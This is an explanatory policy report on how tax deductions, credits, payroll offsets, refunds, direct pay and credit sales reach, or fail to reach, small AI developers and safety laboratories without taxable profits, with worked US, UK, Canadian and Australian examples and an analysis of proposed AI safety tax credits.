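# Public subsidies for AI compute and safety work: reaching developers without large revenues

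## Why do ordinary tax breaks miss developers without profits?

Governments that want more research can either pay for it directly, through grants and public laboratories, or collect less tax from the companies that do it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) cites an official estimate that the US research tax credit, which dates from 1981, will cost the federal government $188.9 billion in revenue from fiscal year 2025 to 2029. Most of that money goes to big companies. In 2013, the latest year with published figures, corporations with receipts of $250 million or more filed 14% of the claims and received 85% of the value.

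Most tax relief reduces a tax bill, so it does little for small developers, which often owe no tax. A small developer is a company, nonprofit or research group that builds or studies AI and has too little revenue to make a taxable profit or cross the thresholds in AI laws. Its main costs are salaries and compute, meaning time on the specialised machines that train and run AI models. Some small developers do safety work, which is research, testing and engineering meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, though people disagree about what counts.

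### One research bill, five kinds of support

Take a company that spends $1 million on research in a year. A deduction lowers the company's taxable profit, so its value is the cost of the research multiplied by the tax rate, as the Tax Policy Center's *What are tax credits and how do they differ from tax deductions?* explains. The US federal rate on corporate profit is 21%. PwC's *Section 174A restores optionality to tax treatment of US research activities* (2025) reports that companies can deduct the whole cost of domestic research, including software development, at once for tax years beginning after 2024.

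A tax credit reduces the tax bill dollar for dollar. Suppose the credit is 25% of research spending, a round number for illustration. This is generous, since the Congressional Research Service puts the average effective rate of the US credit at 8.2%. A non-refundable credit can reduce the tax bill only to zero, while a refundable credit also entitles the developer to any remaining amount in cash from the tax authority.

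A carryforward partly offsets the non-refundable rule by letting a company save a tax break it could not use and apply it in later years. In the United States, a company can carry an unused research credit back one year or forward up to 20. Losses fall under the Internal Revenue Code's *§ 172. Net operating loss deduction*, which lets a company carry forward a loss from 2018 or later indefinitely, but in most cases the loss can offset no more than 80% of a later year's taxable income.

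With a grant, an agency chooses the recipient and pays an agreed share of the cost directly, rather than through the tax return. This example uses a grant of $250,000 to keep the comparison fair.

| Support for a $1 million research bill | Company with ample taxable profit | Company with no taxable profit |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction at a 21% tax rate | $210,000 less tax this year | Nothing this year; a larger loss to carry forward |
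| Non-refundable credit of 25% | $250,000 less tax this year | Nothing this year |
| Carryforward of that credit | Not needed | About $47,000 in today's money, on the assumptions explained next |
| Refundable credit of 25% | $250,000 less tax this year | $250,000 in cash after filing |
| Grant of $250,000 | $250,000, if selected | $250,000, if selected |

The profitable company gains $407,500 from the first two rows combined, rather than their sum of $460,000, because US law requires a company that claims the credit either to reduce its deduction by the amount of the credit or to take a smaller credit. The company without profit gains nothing from the credit or the deduction until it owes tax.

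### What waiting costs

Supporters of non-refundable credits can fairly reply that the credit is only late. How much that matters depends on how long the company waits and whether it lives long enough to collect. Assume that the company first owes enough tax in year 8, that money loses 10% of its value to the company for each year of delay, and that the company has a 40% chance of surviving to use the credit:

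$250,000 × 0.40 ÷ 1.10⁸ ≈ $47,000

Delay alone cuts the credit's value to about $117,000, and the risk of failure removes most of what remains, leaving the company with roughly 19 cents on the dollar.

These inputs are illustrative, but the survival figure is close to observed rates. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 39.9% of private-sector establishments born in March 2013 were still operating eight years later. In the information sector, which covers much of the software business, the share was 33.7%, which would lower the result to about $39,000. An establishment is a single place of business, not necessarily a whole company, and one that survives may not be profitable, so using 40% probably overstates the credit's value. If the company became profitable sooner and could use the credit in year 4, the information sector's four-year survival rate of 49.5% would make it worth about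 $85,000 today, still only a third of its face value.

Even in its first profitable year, a company may be unable to use its full tax credit, because losses carried forward from earlier years first reduce its taxable income. If those losses are large enough, they cancel 80% of its income, and it owes tax on the remaining fifth. US law then lets business credits offset the first $25,000 of tax in full but only three-quarters of the tax above that. To use a $250,000 credit in one year, the company needs a tax bill of $325,000, which means about $7.7 million of income before the losses are deducted. Without old losses, it would need about $1.5 million. Special limits on carried losses also apply when a company changes owners, which is a problem for start-ups that hope to be bought.

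The Belfer Center's *Supporting a Public Purpose in Research & Development* (2021) proposes that start-ups "bank" research credits they cannot yet use on their balance sheets, pledge them as collateral and pass them on to a buyer. The right to sell matters most, because a lender would lend little against a credit that only a fragile borrower can ever use, for the same reasons that the credit is worth only $47,000 to the borrower.

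### Four recipients and the taxes they owe

Small developers do not all lack tax bills in the same way, and four invented but typical cases show the differences under US rules.

The start-up spends $1.2 million a year on salaries and $0.8 million on rented compute. It has no profit to tax, but it owes payroll tax on the salaries. Kaercher (2023), in *Written Testimony for Hearing, “American Ingenuity”*, told a congressional committee how certain young companies can already set research credits against payroll tax. But the compute bill, which is 40% of the start-up's spending, creates no payroll tax.

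The nonprofit safety laboratory is exempt from tax on the money it raises and spends for its charitable purpose. It may owe tax on profit from unrelated business, and it owes payroll tax on its staff. A carryforward is worth nothing to it, because a laboratory funded by donations will normally never have taxable profit, whereas a start-up can hope for some in year 8.

The university group is not a separate taxpayer. The university employs the researchers, owes the payroll tax on their wages and is usually exempt from income tax. Any tax relief goes to the university, and the group benefits only if the administration passes it on.

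The independent researcher has no company or charity, so owes income tax on net earnings as an individual, plus self-employment tax in place of payroll tax. In a year with paid work, a deduction for compute has some value, but less for researchers with lower incomes. In the Tax Policy Center's example, a $10,000 deduction saves $1,200 for someone in the 12% bracket and $3,200 for someone in the 32% bracket. In a year spent living on savings, there may be no income to deduct from. The IRS, the US tax authority, generally allows individuals to carry a loss from such a year forward but not back, with the same 80% ceiling. A carried loss does not reduce self-employment tax, according to the tax guide *Net Operating Losses (NOLs)*.

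A refundable credit would be worth the same in the good year and the bad one. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities gives the example of a $2,000 personal credit. A filer who owes no tax gets nothing if the credit is non-refundable, but gets the full $2,000 if it is refundable and the filer has earned at least $2,000 from work.

### Small and loss-making are different conditions

A company without taxable profit may still be large. Kaercher notes that semiconductor plants can cost billions of dollars, so even large corporations may not owe enough tax in one year to use all the credits they earn. Congress made the credit for those plants payable in cash partly for that reason. An AI laboratory with billions in revenue can be in the same position if its deductible spending on research and computing exceeds its revenue.

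Published losses do not show which AI developers lack taxable profits, because tax law has its own definition of profit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that the company's share prospectus showed a net loss of $80.7 billion on that revenue in the first half of 2026. The loss came largely from a rise in the value of bonds that holders can convert into shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). That rise was not money the company spent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same prospectus as showing a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the six months, and called the company profitable. None of these figures shows how much taxable profit Anthropic had.

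A 25% refundable credit with no size limit would pay $500,000 to a start-up that spent $2 million on qualifying research. It would pay $1 billion to a large laboratory with $4 billion of qualifying research and no taxable profit, as much as it would pay to 2,000 such start-ups. A programme meant for small developers therefore needs a test of size as well as a test of profit, and it could use the revenue thresholds already in some AI laws.

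### Two reasons for public money

Research often benefits people who did not pay for it, and economists call these benefits spillovers. A company that invents a better way to test a model for dangerous behaviour bears the whole cost, while its rivals can copy the method and the public gets much of the protection. The company will therefore do less of this work than society would want. For research in general, the Congressional Research Service reports that estimates of the return to society are typically two to four times the return to the firm. It calculates that those ratios would justify an effective credit of 14% to 21%, well above the present 8.2%. Research can also have harmful spillovers, since rivals racing for the same discovery may together spend too much, but the studies it reviews find that the benefits are larger.

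These averages cover all research and do not measure safety work separately. An ordinary research credit also does not single out the projects with the largest benefits to others. Work on better-targeted advertising qualifies too, according to the Belfer Center's brief. Spillovers are a strong reason in principle to subsidise safety work, but doing so requires a definition of safety work, which a general credit does not contain.

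The other justification is that a young organisation may fail to raise money for a project that would repay its cost, because it has no track record or collateral and outsiders cannot easily judge the work. Kaercher cites research suggesting that small businesses respond more to some investment incentives than large public corporations do. If relief does not reach small businesses, more of it goes to large firms for work they would have done anyway.

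Spillovers and a shortage of finance justify different kinds of subsidy. Spillovers occur whoever does the research, so they justify paying both large and small laboratories for safety work. They are also a reason not to tie the subsidy to tax owed, since a safety test is just as useful if its inventor made a loss. Kaercher cites Lily Batchelder and colleagues, who argue that a uniform refundable credit is the most efficient default when the government has no good evidence that benefits or responses differ between groups. A shortage of finance justifies giving young organisations cash early, but it gives no reason to favour safety work over other sound projects. It is also a weak reason to subsidise a laboratory that investors are eager to fund. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, so any case for subsidising it has to rest on spillovers.

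Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates what people alive today should pay to reduce their risk of death from AI, which gives one measure of how much safety spending spillovers could justify. His baseline assumes a one-time 1% chance of human extinction over about a decade. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that a full year's national income would remove half of the removable part. It values each life at $10 million, a standard figure in US safety policy, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year. Across 10 million simulations with other values for these inputs, the average is 8.1%, and the best level is at least 1% in 65.1% of runs.

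But in 33.1% of the model's runs, the best amount to spend is zero because the benefit would be less than the cost. In the baseline, removing the half of the extinction risk that spending can address is worth about 60% of a year's GDP. Jones multiplies this by the effectiveness of spending (0.5) and by the ten years available, and gets 3. Spending is worthwhile when the product exceeds 1. If the extinction risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product falls to 0.3, so the best amount is zero.

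The results depend heavily on the effectiveness figure, which is an assumption because nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of safety work removes. The 65.1% also depends on Jones's choices, since it is the share of simulations over ranges he chose, and it is not the probability that heavy spending is right. His model covers all spending that reduces the risk, whoever does it, and does not determine which policy is best. He ends by asking whether governments should tax the processors that AI runs on and use the revenue to fund safety research.

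## How can a tax credit pay a company that owes no tax?

Governments have four ways to pay a research credit to a company with no taxable profit, which might otherwise wait years to use it. They can let the company use the credit to reduce its payroll tax, which it owes even without a profit. They can refund the unused credit in cash. They can use direct pay, which treats the credit as tax already paid, so even a tax-exempt body can receive the money. Or they can let the company sell the credit to a taxpayer who owes tax.

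The United States offers only the payroll offset for its general research credit. Congress has reserved direct payment and the sale of credits mainly for clean energy and chip factories. Britain, Canada and Australia do pay research refunds to some loss-making companies.

### Who can use the payroll offset

Congress created the payroll tax offset in 2015, in section 41(h) of the tax code, and doubled its annual limit in 2022. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025) set out the current tests. A company must have gross receipts below $5 million in the year of the claim and no receipts before the five-year period ending with that year. It can elect to use up to $500,000 of each year's credit against payroll tax, and can make that election for no more than five years.

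The age test runs from the year of a company's first receipts, regardless of when it incorporated. A company with its first receipts in 2022 could use the offset for 2022 through 2026. Interest on a bank balance counts as a receipt, so a start-up that keeps the money it raised in an interest-bearing account may start its five years long before it has a product.

For these tests, the IRS treats companies under common control as one taxpayer. They share a single $500,000 limit and must add their receipts together, so a large laboratory cannot qualify by moving its research into a small subsidiary. The receipts test also excludes large companies that lose money. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 3,000 times the full-year receipts limit.

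Tax-exempt organisations cannot use the offset. This excludes nonprofit safety laboratories, even those that employ the same kind of staff as a start-up and owe the same payroll tax on their salaries. An independent researcher can qualify in principle, because the rules admit individuals in business whose total receipts pass the tests. But the offset reduces only the employer's tax on employees' wages, so a researcher with no employees cannot benefit from it.

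### How and when the money arrives

The company claims the credit in two stages. First, it works out its research credit on Form 6765, enters the amount it wants to use against payroll tax, and attaches the form to its income tax return. A corporation can apply to payroll tax only the part of the credit it cannot use against income tax, so it must also complete Form 3800, which shows that amount. The company then attaches Form 8974 to its payroll tax return, which most employers file every quarter. Many start-ups leave payroll to an outside firm, and the IRS's *Qualified small business payroll tax credit for increasing research activities* explains how such a firm can claim the credit for its clients.

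The company has to make the election on an original income tax return filed by the due date, including any extension. If it forgets, it cannot make the election on an amended return, and it cannot use that year's credit until it has taxable profit.

The offset starts with the first calendar quarter that begins after the company files its income tax return. In an example from the IRS's *Instructions for Form 8974* (2024), a company files its 2024 return on March 17, 2025, and first uses the credit for the April to June quarter, on a payroll return due by July 31. The company therefore waits at least 15 months for a saving on research it paid for in January 2024. If it had filed on April 1, it would have had to wait for the quarter beginning in July. A company that takes an extension and files in October waits until the following January, two years after its first research spending.

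The company benefits by paying the IRS less payroll tax, not by receiving a cheque. The credit first reduces the employer's Social Security tax, up to $250,000 a quarter, and then the employer's Medicare tax. Any unused credit carries over to the next quarter. The statute, reprinted in San José State University's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (2022), sets no deadline for using it, so a company can keep using old credits after its fifth election.

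### Why payroll tax limits AI start-ups

The start-up introduced earlier spends $1.2 million a year on salaries and $0.8 million on rented compute. Assume that it has spent the same amounts for several years, that all $2 million counts as qualifying research, and that every salary is below the ceiling for Social Security tax, which is $184,500 in 2026. Under the simplified method in the U.S. Code's *Credit for increasing research activities*, the credit is 14% of the amount by which this year's research spending exceeds half the average of the previous three years:

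14% × ($2,000,000 − $1,000,000) = $140,000

Under section 280C of the tax code, the company can keep its full deduction if it accepts a smaller credit of $110,600, which is 79% of the full $140,000.

Employers pay 6.2% of wages in Social Security tax and 1.45% in Medicare tax:

$1,200,000 × 7.65% = $91,800

Even the smaller version of the credit is more than the company can use in a year. If the company instead spent $0.4 million on salaries and $1.6 million on compute, the credit would stay the same because total research spending would not change, but payroll tax would fall to $30,600.

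| Per year | $1.2m salaries, $0.8m compute | $0.4m salaries, $1.6m compute |
|---|---|---|
| Credit if all spending qualifies | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| Credit if only salaries qualify | $84,000 | $28,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $91,800 | $30,600 |
| Saving if all spending qualifies | $91,800 | $30,600 |
| Saving if only salaries qualify | $84,000 | $28,000 |

*The credits are before the section 280C reduction.*

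Over five years, each company earns $700,000 of credit. The company with more staff can use $459,000 of it in five years of payroll returns. The compute-heavy company can use only $153,000 and would need almost 23 years to use the full $700,000, which is longer than most start-ups could count on lasting.

High salaries make the problem worse. Four researchers paid $300,000 each cost the same $1.2 million, but their employer owes Social Security tax only on the first $184,500 of each salary, so its payroll tax comes to about $63,000.

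A larger credit would not help either company. Under the regular method, the credit is 20% of research spending above a base amount, which must be at least half of this year's spending. A start-up with low receipts uses that minimum, so its credit is 20% of $1 million, or $200,000. That is $60,000 more than under the simplified method, but the start-up saves nothing more this year because it has no payroll tax left to offset.

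*R&D Tax Credit Expansion Act*, Hassan and Tillis's summary of an earlier Senate bill, lists the payroll ceiling among the restrictions that keep start-ups from using the credit. Congress has since raised the dollar limit and allowed the credit to offset Medicare tax as well. These changes help companies with large payrolls more than those with large compute bills.

### Does rented compute qualify?

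The example assumed that the whole compute bill counts as research spending, which is generous. The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot* traces the rental rules to 1989, when companies bought time on distant mainframes. Rental costs count only if someone else owns and operates the computer, it is off the company's premises, and the company is not its primary user.

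Cloud computing usually meets the location test. The primary-use test is harder, because the regulations do not define the term and a customer may not know which machines ran its work or who else used them. If "primary" means more than half the time, a start-up that rents a few hours on shared processors has a good case. One that reserves a whole cluster for a three-month training run may fail, even though its spending is closer to the expensive research computing that Congress had in mind.

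Whether compute counts toward the credit makes little difference to a company that relies on the payroll offset. With steady spending, the simplified credit equals 7% of research costs, while payroll tax equals 7.65% of wages, so the credit on research salaries offsets nearly all the payroll tax on those salaries. Counting compute raises the first company's annual saving by only $7,800. The compute-heavy company gains $2,600, on a compute bill of $1.6 million. Clearer cloud rules would be worth much more if the credit were refundable.

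Some safety work would not qualify either. The research must aim at a new or improved product, process, technique or software that the company will sell, license or use in its business. The tax code excludes social science, routine quality testing and research after commercial production begins. Building a new tool to detect deception in AI models would probably qualify, but surveying how people rely on chatbots or rerunning standard safety tests on a model already on sale probably would not. The code also excludes research to the extent that a grant or contract pays for it.

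### Two bills to widen the offset

Members of Congress introduced two bills in 2025 that would make more companies eligible. Representative Joe Neguse sponsored the *Research and Development Tax Credit Expansion Act of 2025* (H.R. 4933). Senator Todd Young introduced the *American Innovation and Jobs Act* (S. 1639), with 35 cosponsors.

| | Current law | H.R. 4933 | S. 1639 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual receipts must be below | $5 million | $10 million | $15 million |
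| Period since first receipts | 5 years | 10 years | 8 years |
| Small receipts ignored in the age test | None | Up to $25,000 a year | Up to $25,000 a year |
| Annual limit on the offset | $500,000 | $500,000, rising with inflation | $500,000, rising in steps to $750,000 |
| Number of elections | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Taxes the credit can reduce | Social Security and Medicare | Social Security, Medicare and federal unemployment tax | Social Security only |
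| Simplified credit in the start-up's case | $140,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Usable in one year | $91,800 | About $92,200, with ten employees | $74,400 |

Both bills would help companies that are slow to earn revenue, and under the $25,000 allowance, a little bank interest would not start the age test. H.R. 4933 would also raise the simplified credit for new companies. One that spent $2 million in its first year of research would earn $400,000, compared with $120,000 today.

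But neither bill removes the payroll limit. H.R. 4933 lets the credit also offset federal unemployment tax, which is usually only $42 per employee a year. S. 1639 raises the start-up's credit by $60,000, but it also removes Medicare tax from the offset, which cuts the amount the start-up can use in a year by $17,400. Raising the annual limit helps only companies that owe more than $500,000 in payroll tax, which takes at least $6.5 million in wages.

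The Senate bill would also restore immediate deduction of research costs. Congress has since done this for domestic research through another law, but the changes to the payroll offset remain proposals. In June 2026, PolicySoup's *Research and Development Tax Credit Expansion Act of 2025* still listed the House bill with the Committee on Ways and Means. LegiList's *American Innovation and Jobs Act* listed the Senate bill's referral to the Committee on Finance as its latest action. Both bills will lapse unless they become law before this Congress ends in January 2027.

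### Refunds in Britain, Canada and Australia

A refundable credit does not depend on payroll, because the company claims it on its income tax return. Congress has created such credits for businesses before. Kaercher gives the example of a fully refundable credit for paid leave, created in 2020 for employers with fewer than 500 workers. The usual objection is fraud, since the IRS generally audits a claim long after it has paid the refund. A payroll offset is harder to exploit with a fake company, because the claimant must owe tax on wages to benefit.

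Three countries already pay refunds for research. The table gives their main rules at the end of 2025, including changes the Canadian government announced in its November budget.

| | UK: enhanced support for research-intensive companies | Canada: Scientific Research and Experimental Development credit | Australia: Research and Development Tax Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from 100 of qualifying spending | Up to about 27 | 35 | 43.5 for a company taxed at 25% |
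| Limit | £20,000 plus three times payroll taxes, with an exemption | First C$6 million of spending a year at the full rate | First A$150 million of spending a year at the full rate |
| Size test | Fewer than 500 staff, plus a limit on turnover or assets | Spending limit shrinks as taxable capital rises from C$15 million to C$75 million | Group turnover below A$20 million |
| Usual delay after a complete claim | About 40 days | About 60 days, or 180 if officials review the claim | No fixed period; the company must first register its research |
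| Rented compute | Qualifies, including cloud services | Treatment of cloud services is less clear | Qualifies to the extent that registered research uses it |

The delay in the table starts only after the financial year has ended and the company has prepared its tax return. None of the three schemes pays for compute when the developer has to buy it, so a start-up still needs investors, a loan or savings to cover the bill for a year or more.

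The British scheme admits a loss-making company only if research makes up at least 30% of its total spending, a test that most AI start-ups would pass. The company adds 86% to its qualifying costs, which increases its loss for tax purposes, and then gives up that loss in return for a payment of 14.5%. On £2 million of research, the calculation is:

£2,000,000 × 186% × 14.5% = £539,400

This payment is still capped at £20,000 plus three times payroll taxes, unless the company is exempt. Those taxes include the income tax and social insurance that the employer withholds from its staff, so the cap is much looser than the American one. It would reduce the refund in this example only if payroll taxes came to less than about £173,000. A company with £1.2 million in salaries would normally be well above that figure, while one with £0.4 million could fall slightly below it. A company is exempt if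 its own staff create or manage its intellectual property and it buys little research from related companies. Many compute-heavy start-ups should qualify.

Canada pays its full 35% refund mainly to private companies under Canadian control. A start-up spending C$2 million would receive C$700,000 if everything qualified. If only its C$1.2 million in salaries qualified, it would receive C$420,000, before adding a standard allowance for overheads. Whether compute qualifies therefore matters far more than it does under the American offset. Canada stopped covering payments to lease research equipment in 2014, and the government announced in December 2024 that it would cover them again. It is less clear how far that change covers cloud services, since the customer does not lease a particular machine.

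Australia's headline rate is the highest of the three, but its credit replaces the ordinary deduction. On A$2 million of research, a small company with no taxable profit receives A$870,000 and gives up a deduction that could later have saved it A$500,000 in tax. The extra subsidy is therefore A$370,000, and the other A$500,000 is the value of the lost deduction, paid early. Early payment is still very valuable to a company that may not survive to use the deduction. The British company also gives up its loss, but the Canadian company keeps most of its deductions, so Australia's lead is smaller than the difference in headline rates.

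All three refunds are far larger than the American offset, which returns 4.6% of the first start-up's research spending in a year and 1.5% of the compute-heavy company's. But the American company keeps its research loss, which it can deduct from later profits.

A large company that makes a loss can get cash in Britain, but generally not in Australia or Canada. Australia gives a loss-making company with turnover above A$20 million only a non-refundable offset, and Canada generally gives large companies a 15% credit that it does not refund. In Britain, a large company without profit can use a separate scheme, which pays a 20% credit minus notional tax at 19% of the credit. That leaves about 16% of qualifying spending in cash, so a large AI laboratory doing its research in Britain could receive a substantial sum while making losses.

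These schemes do little for developers that are not companies. Tax-exempt nonprofits generally cannot claim the refunds. Britain and Australia also restrict the refunds to companies, which excludes independent researchers. Canada gives individuals in business a smaller credit and refunds part of it, equal to about 6% of their qualifying spending, but they cannot count the value of their own labour.

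### Direct pay

Direct pay lets nonprofits benefit from a tax credit by counting the credit as tax already paid. If a charity owes no income tax and earns a $100,000 credit, the IRS refunds the $100,000 as an overpayment.

Congress applied direct pay widely in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Section 6417 of the tax code opens twelve energy credits to tax-exempt organisations, state and local governments, tribal governments and certain public utilities. Ordinary companies cannot choose direct pay for most of those credits, but Kaercher notes that they can receive cash for the first five years of a project under some credits connected with manufacturing and emerging technologies.

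The recipient first completes the project and registers it with the IRS, which issues a registration number. After its tax year ends, the recipient claims the credit on a tax return, even if it does not normally have to file one, and the IRS pays after processing the return. A nonprofit that installs equipment in January may therefore wait well over a year for payment, and it must buy the equipment with other money.

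The research credit is not among the twelve credits. A nonprofit safety laboratory can receive a direct payment for eligible energy equipment on its building but not for its research. Congress could add the research credit to the list, but the laboratory would also need relief from the rule that excludes grant-funded research, since grants may provide most of its budget.

A narrower credit of this kind already exists for employee health insurance. Under the tax code section reprinted in Athena Tax's *Employee health insurance expenses of small employers*, a small tax-exempt employer that owes no income tax can still receive a credit, up to the amount of its payroll taxes. A research credit on the same terms would cover nonprofits, but compute-heavy laboratories would again have too little payroll tax to collect the full amount.

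An earlier programme paid cash directly rather than through a tax return. Developers of wind and solar projects had long relied on investors who put money into a project in exchange for its tax credits, an arrangement called tax equity. When corporate profits fell in the financial crisis, investors had less tax to reduce and lost interest in the credits. Section 1603 of the 2009 recovery act therefore let developers take a cash grant instead, worth 30% of the cost of most eligible projects. Developers applied to the Treasury once a project was in service, and the law required payment within 60 days.

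The grants were available to companies without taxable profit, but not to governments or tax-exempt organisations. Section 6417 covers those bodies but excludes most companies. A programme for small AI developers would have to admit both groups explicitly. Payment within 60 days of an approved purchase would suit small developers better than waiting for an annual tax return.

### Selling the credit

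Tax equity was an indirect way to sell a credit. The developer and an investor typically formed a partnership in which the investor put in cash and took most of the tax benefits until it had earned an agreed return. Kaercher explains that investors preferred large projects and established technologies because each deal required costly legal work and vetting. Small developers had trouble finding partners.

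Section 6418, also part of the 2022 law, allows the direct sale of many energy credits. The seller registers the project with the IRS and sells the credit to an unrelated buyer for cash at an agreed price. Both report the transfer on their tax returns. The seller owes no tax on the payment, and the buyer can neither deduct it nor resell the credit. Because the parties choose when to close the deal, the seller may receive the money before it files a return. Organizations that can use section 6417 must claim direct pay and cannot sell their credits.

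The buyer of a tax credit wants a discount, since it gains nothing from paying one dollar to save one dollar. It also takes on risk, because the IRS can recover the tax and add a penalty if the credit was too large. In 2024, credits from large projects commonly sold for somewhat more than 90 cents on the dollar, and smaller or riskier ones sold for less.

Companies cannot sell the research credit under section 6418, but the market for energy credits suggests what might happen if Congress changed that. At 93 cents on the dollar, the start-up's $140,000 credit would bring in $130,200. If lawyers, insurance and checks cost, say, $50,000, the start-up would keep about $80,000, or 57% of the credit. The same costs would be only 0.05% of a $100 million credit. Buyers would also find a research claim harder to check than a solar farm, because they would have to judge which salaries and computing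 bills met the tax code's definition of research.

Even so, 57 cents is far more than the 19 cents the carryforward was worth in the earlier example. For the compute-heavy company, a sale would bring in more than twice the $30,600 it can save through payroll tax in a year. A marketplace that bundled many small claims could lower the cost of each sale, but a refund would provide the full $140,000 without a buyer or broker.

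### The chip-factory credit and OpenAI's request

Large AI companies have also shown interest in direct pay. Section 48D of the tax code, which Congress enacted in 2022, gives a credit for building factories that make semiconductors or the equipment to manufacture them. In 2025, Congress raised the rate from 25% to 35% for property that enters service after that year, if construction begins by the end of 2026. Any company that qualifies can choose direct pay, whatever its size or revenue.

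In an October 2025 letter to the White House science office, OpenAI asked the administration to support extending this credit to AI data centres and to makers of AI servers and electrical grid equipment, such as transformers. Such an extension would require an act of Congress.

The money would go first to whoever owned the new facilities. A company that put $10 billion of eligible data centre property into service could receive $3.5 billion, even if it had no taxable profit. About 38,000 start-ups like the one in the first example would together save that much in a year through the payroll offset. OpenAI rents much of its computing capacity from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, so part of the benefit would reach it through its suppliers.

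A start-up that rents compute would have nothing to claim because it owns no data centre. The same is true of most nonprofit laboratories, university groups and independent researchers. They would gain only if the subsidy led data-centre owners to add capacity and pass on some of the saving in lower prices.

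## Would the proposed AI safety tax credits reach small developers?

Two proposals would create a tax credit for AI safety work alone, but both are mainly about large laboratories, and small developers would get little from either without changes to the rules. A company can claim the existing general research credit for making a model more powerful as easily as for making it safer. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a technology advocacy group, presented one proposal to Congress in 2025. Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel, who teach law at the University of Alabama, set out the other in a law review in 2026.

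### The proposal to Congress

Axios reported in March 2025 that ARI would start pressing Republicans to include its credit in that year's reconciliation package, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Republicans had almost no interest in new rules on AI, so a financial incentive seemed more likely to win their support.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a short memo to Congress, asks for a credit worth 25% of qualifying investment and recommends that it expire after ten years. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, explains the design in more detail. Eight research areas qualify:

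- security against attacks and unauthorised access
- alignment, which means making AI systems act in line with human values
- transparency
- governance
- data privacy
- safety, in the sense of robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
- fairness
- collaboration between people and AI

A claimant would have to spend more on these areas than it did the year before. It would also have to publish its findings, leaving out sensitive details where necessary, and maintain a public "preparedness framework" that explains how it will test its models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit and could consult agencies with more technical knowledge.

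The list is broader than the existing research credit, which helps some small developers. For example, a survey of how people rely on chatbots could count as work on collaboration between people and AI. The list also covers security and privacy research that a large company may do anyway to protect its products and customers.

### A credit or an exemption?

Haykel illustrates the credit with an imaginary developer called Matrix, which earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. He takes 25% of the $40 million and calls the resulting $10 million the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income. But exempting $10 million of income saves only the tax on it:

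$10,000,000 × 21% = $2,100,000

A true credit would cut Matrix's tax bill by the full $10 million. The exemption is worth 5.25% of the safety spending, less than the 8.2% average effective rate of the general research credit.

ARI probably intends the larger amount. Its memo describes a 25% credit, and Haykel presents the exemption as only one example of how to apply it. The choice between a credit and an exemption matters most for developers without profits. In a footnote, Haykel suggests that for developers operating at a loss the credit could be "refundable, transferable, or tradeable". An exemption could not work that way, because it has no value to a developer without taxable income. The memo to Congress does not mention refunds or sales of the credit, so they are not part of ARI's request.

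### Frontier developers only

Haykel would offer the credit to developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time. The start-up from the earlier examples has a total budget of $2 million a year, far too little to train one. It could not claim the credit even if it sold useful tools for detecting deception in other companies' models. The same limit would exclude most nonprofit laboratories and university groups.

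He focuses on leading developers because they have the money, the expertise and the best access to advanced systems. This is a reasonable case for including them, but not for denying the credit to a smaller organisation doing the same research. ARI's memo does not limit the credit to frontier developers. If Congress followed the memo and made the credit refundable, the start-up could claim it. The nonprofit would also need a direct-pay rule.

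### The spending baseline

Both ARI documents require a claimant to exceed its previous year's safety spending, so that the government does not pay for work already under way. It is unclear whether the 25% credit then applies to all of the claimant's safety spending or only to the increase. The Matrix example applies it to the whole $40 million, but the stated purpose suggests that it should cover only the increase.

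Suppose the start-up begins safety work this year and spends a tenth of its budget, or $200,000, on it every year. It receives $50,000 in the first year because its baseline is zero, then nothing in the next four years because its spending does not rise. Over five years, the credit covers 5% of its safety costs instead of 25%. If the credit covers all safety spending after any increase, the start-up could collect about $50,000 every year by raising its safety spending by a dollar a year.

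A nonprofit laboratory has a different problem, because its budget rises and falls with its grants. The table shows a laboratory that also spent $1 million in the year before the table starts, and assumes the laboratory can receive the credit in cash.

| Year | Safety spending | Credit on the increase only | Credit on all spending in a year of increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.0 million | $0 | $0 |
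| 2 | $1.4 million | $100,000 | $350,000 |
| 3 | $0.9 million | $0 | $0 |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $75,000 | $300,000 |
| Total | $4.5 million | $175,000 | $650,000 |

The laboratory gets back 3.9% of its spending under the narrow reading and 14.4% under the generous one. It gets nothing in year 3, when its grants have shrunk and it most needs the money.

A baseline that moves every year also weakens the incentive for large laboratories. If the credit covers only the increase, an extra dollar of safety work earns 25 cents this year, but it also raises next year's baseline by a dollar and so costs 25 cents of next year's credit. With a 10% discount rate, the net reward is about two cents:

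$0.25 − ($0.25 ÷ 1.10) ≈ $0.023

Congress could avoid this by fixing the baseline at, say, average spending in the three years before the law passed. Steady spenders also do better under the simplified research credit, because its baseline is half their recent average spending.

### The cost of a framework

Haykel lists eight elements a preparedness framework must contain, including security protocols, risk assessments, procedures for responding to incidents and commitments to act if a model crosses a danger threshold. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already publish such frameworks, so meeting the condition would take them little extra work. A small developer would have to write one from scratch and keep it up to date.

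Assume the framework required to claim the credit costs $60,000 a year in staff time and legal advice. The start-up would receive a $50,000 credit on its $200,000 of safety work, so claiming it would lose the company $10,000. It would need $240,000 of other safety spending to break even. Work on the framework might qualify as governance research, in which case the credit would be 25% of $260,000, or $65,000, and the start-up would gain $5,000. For a laboratory claiming a $250 million credit, $60,000 is 0.024% of that amount.

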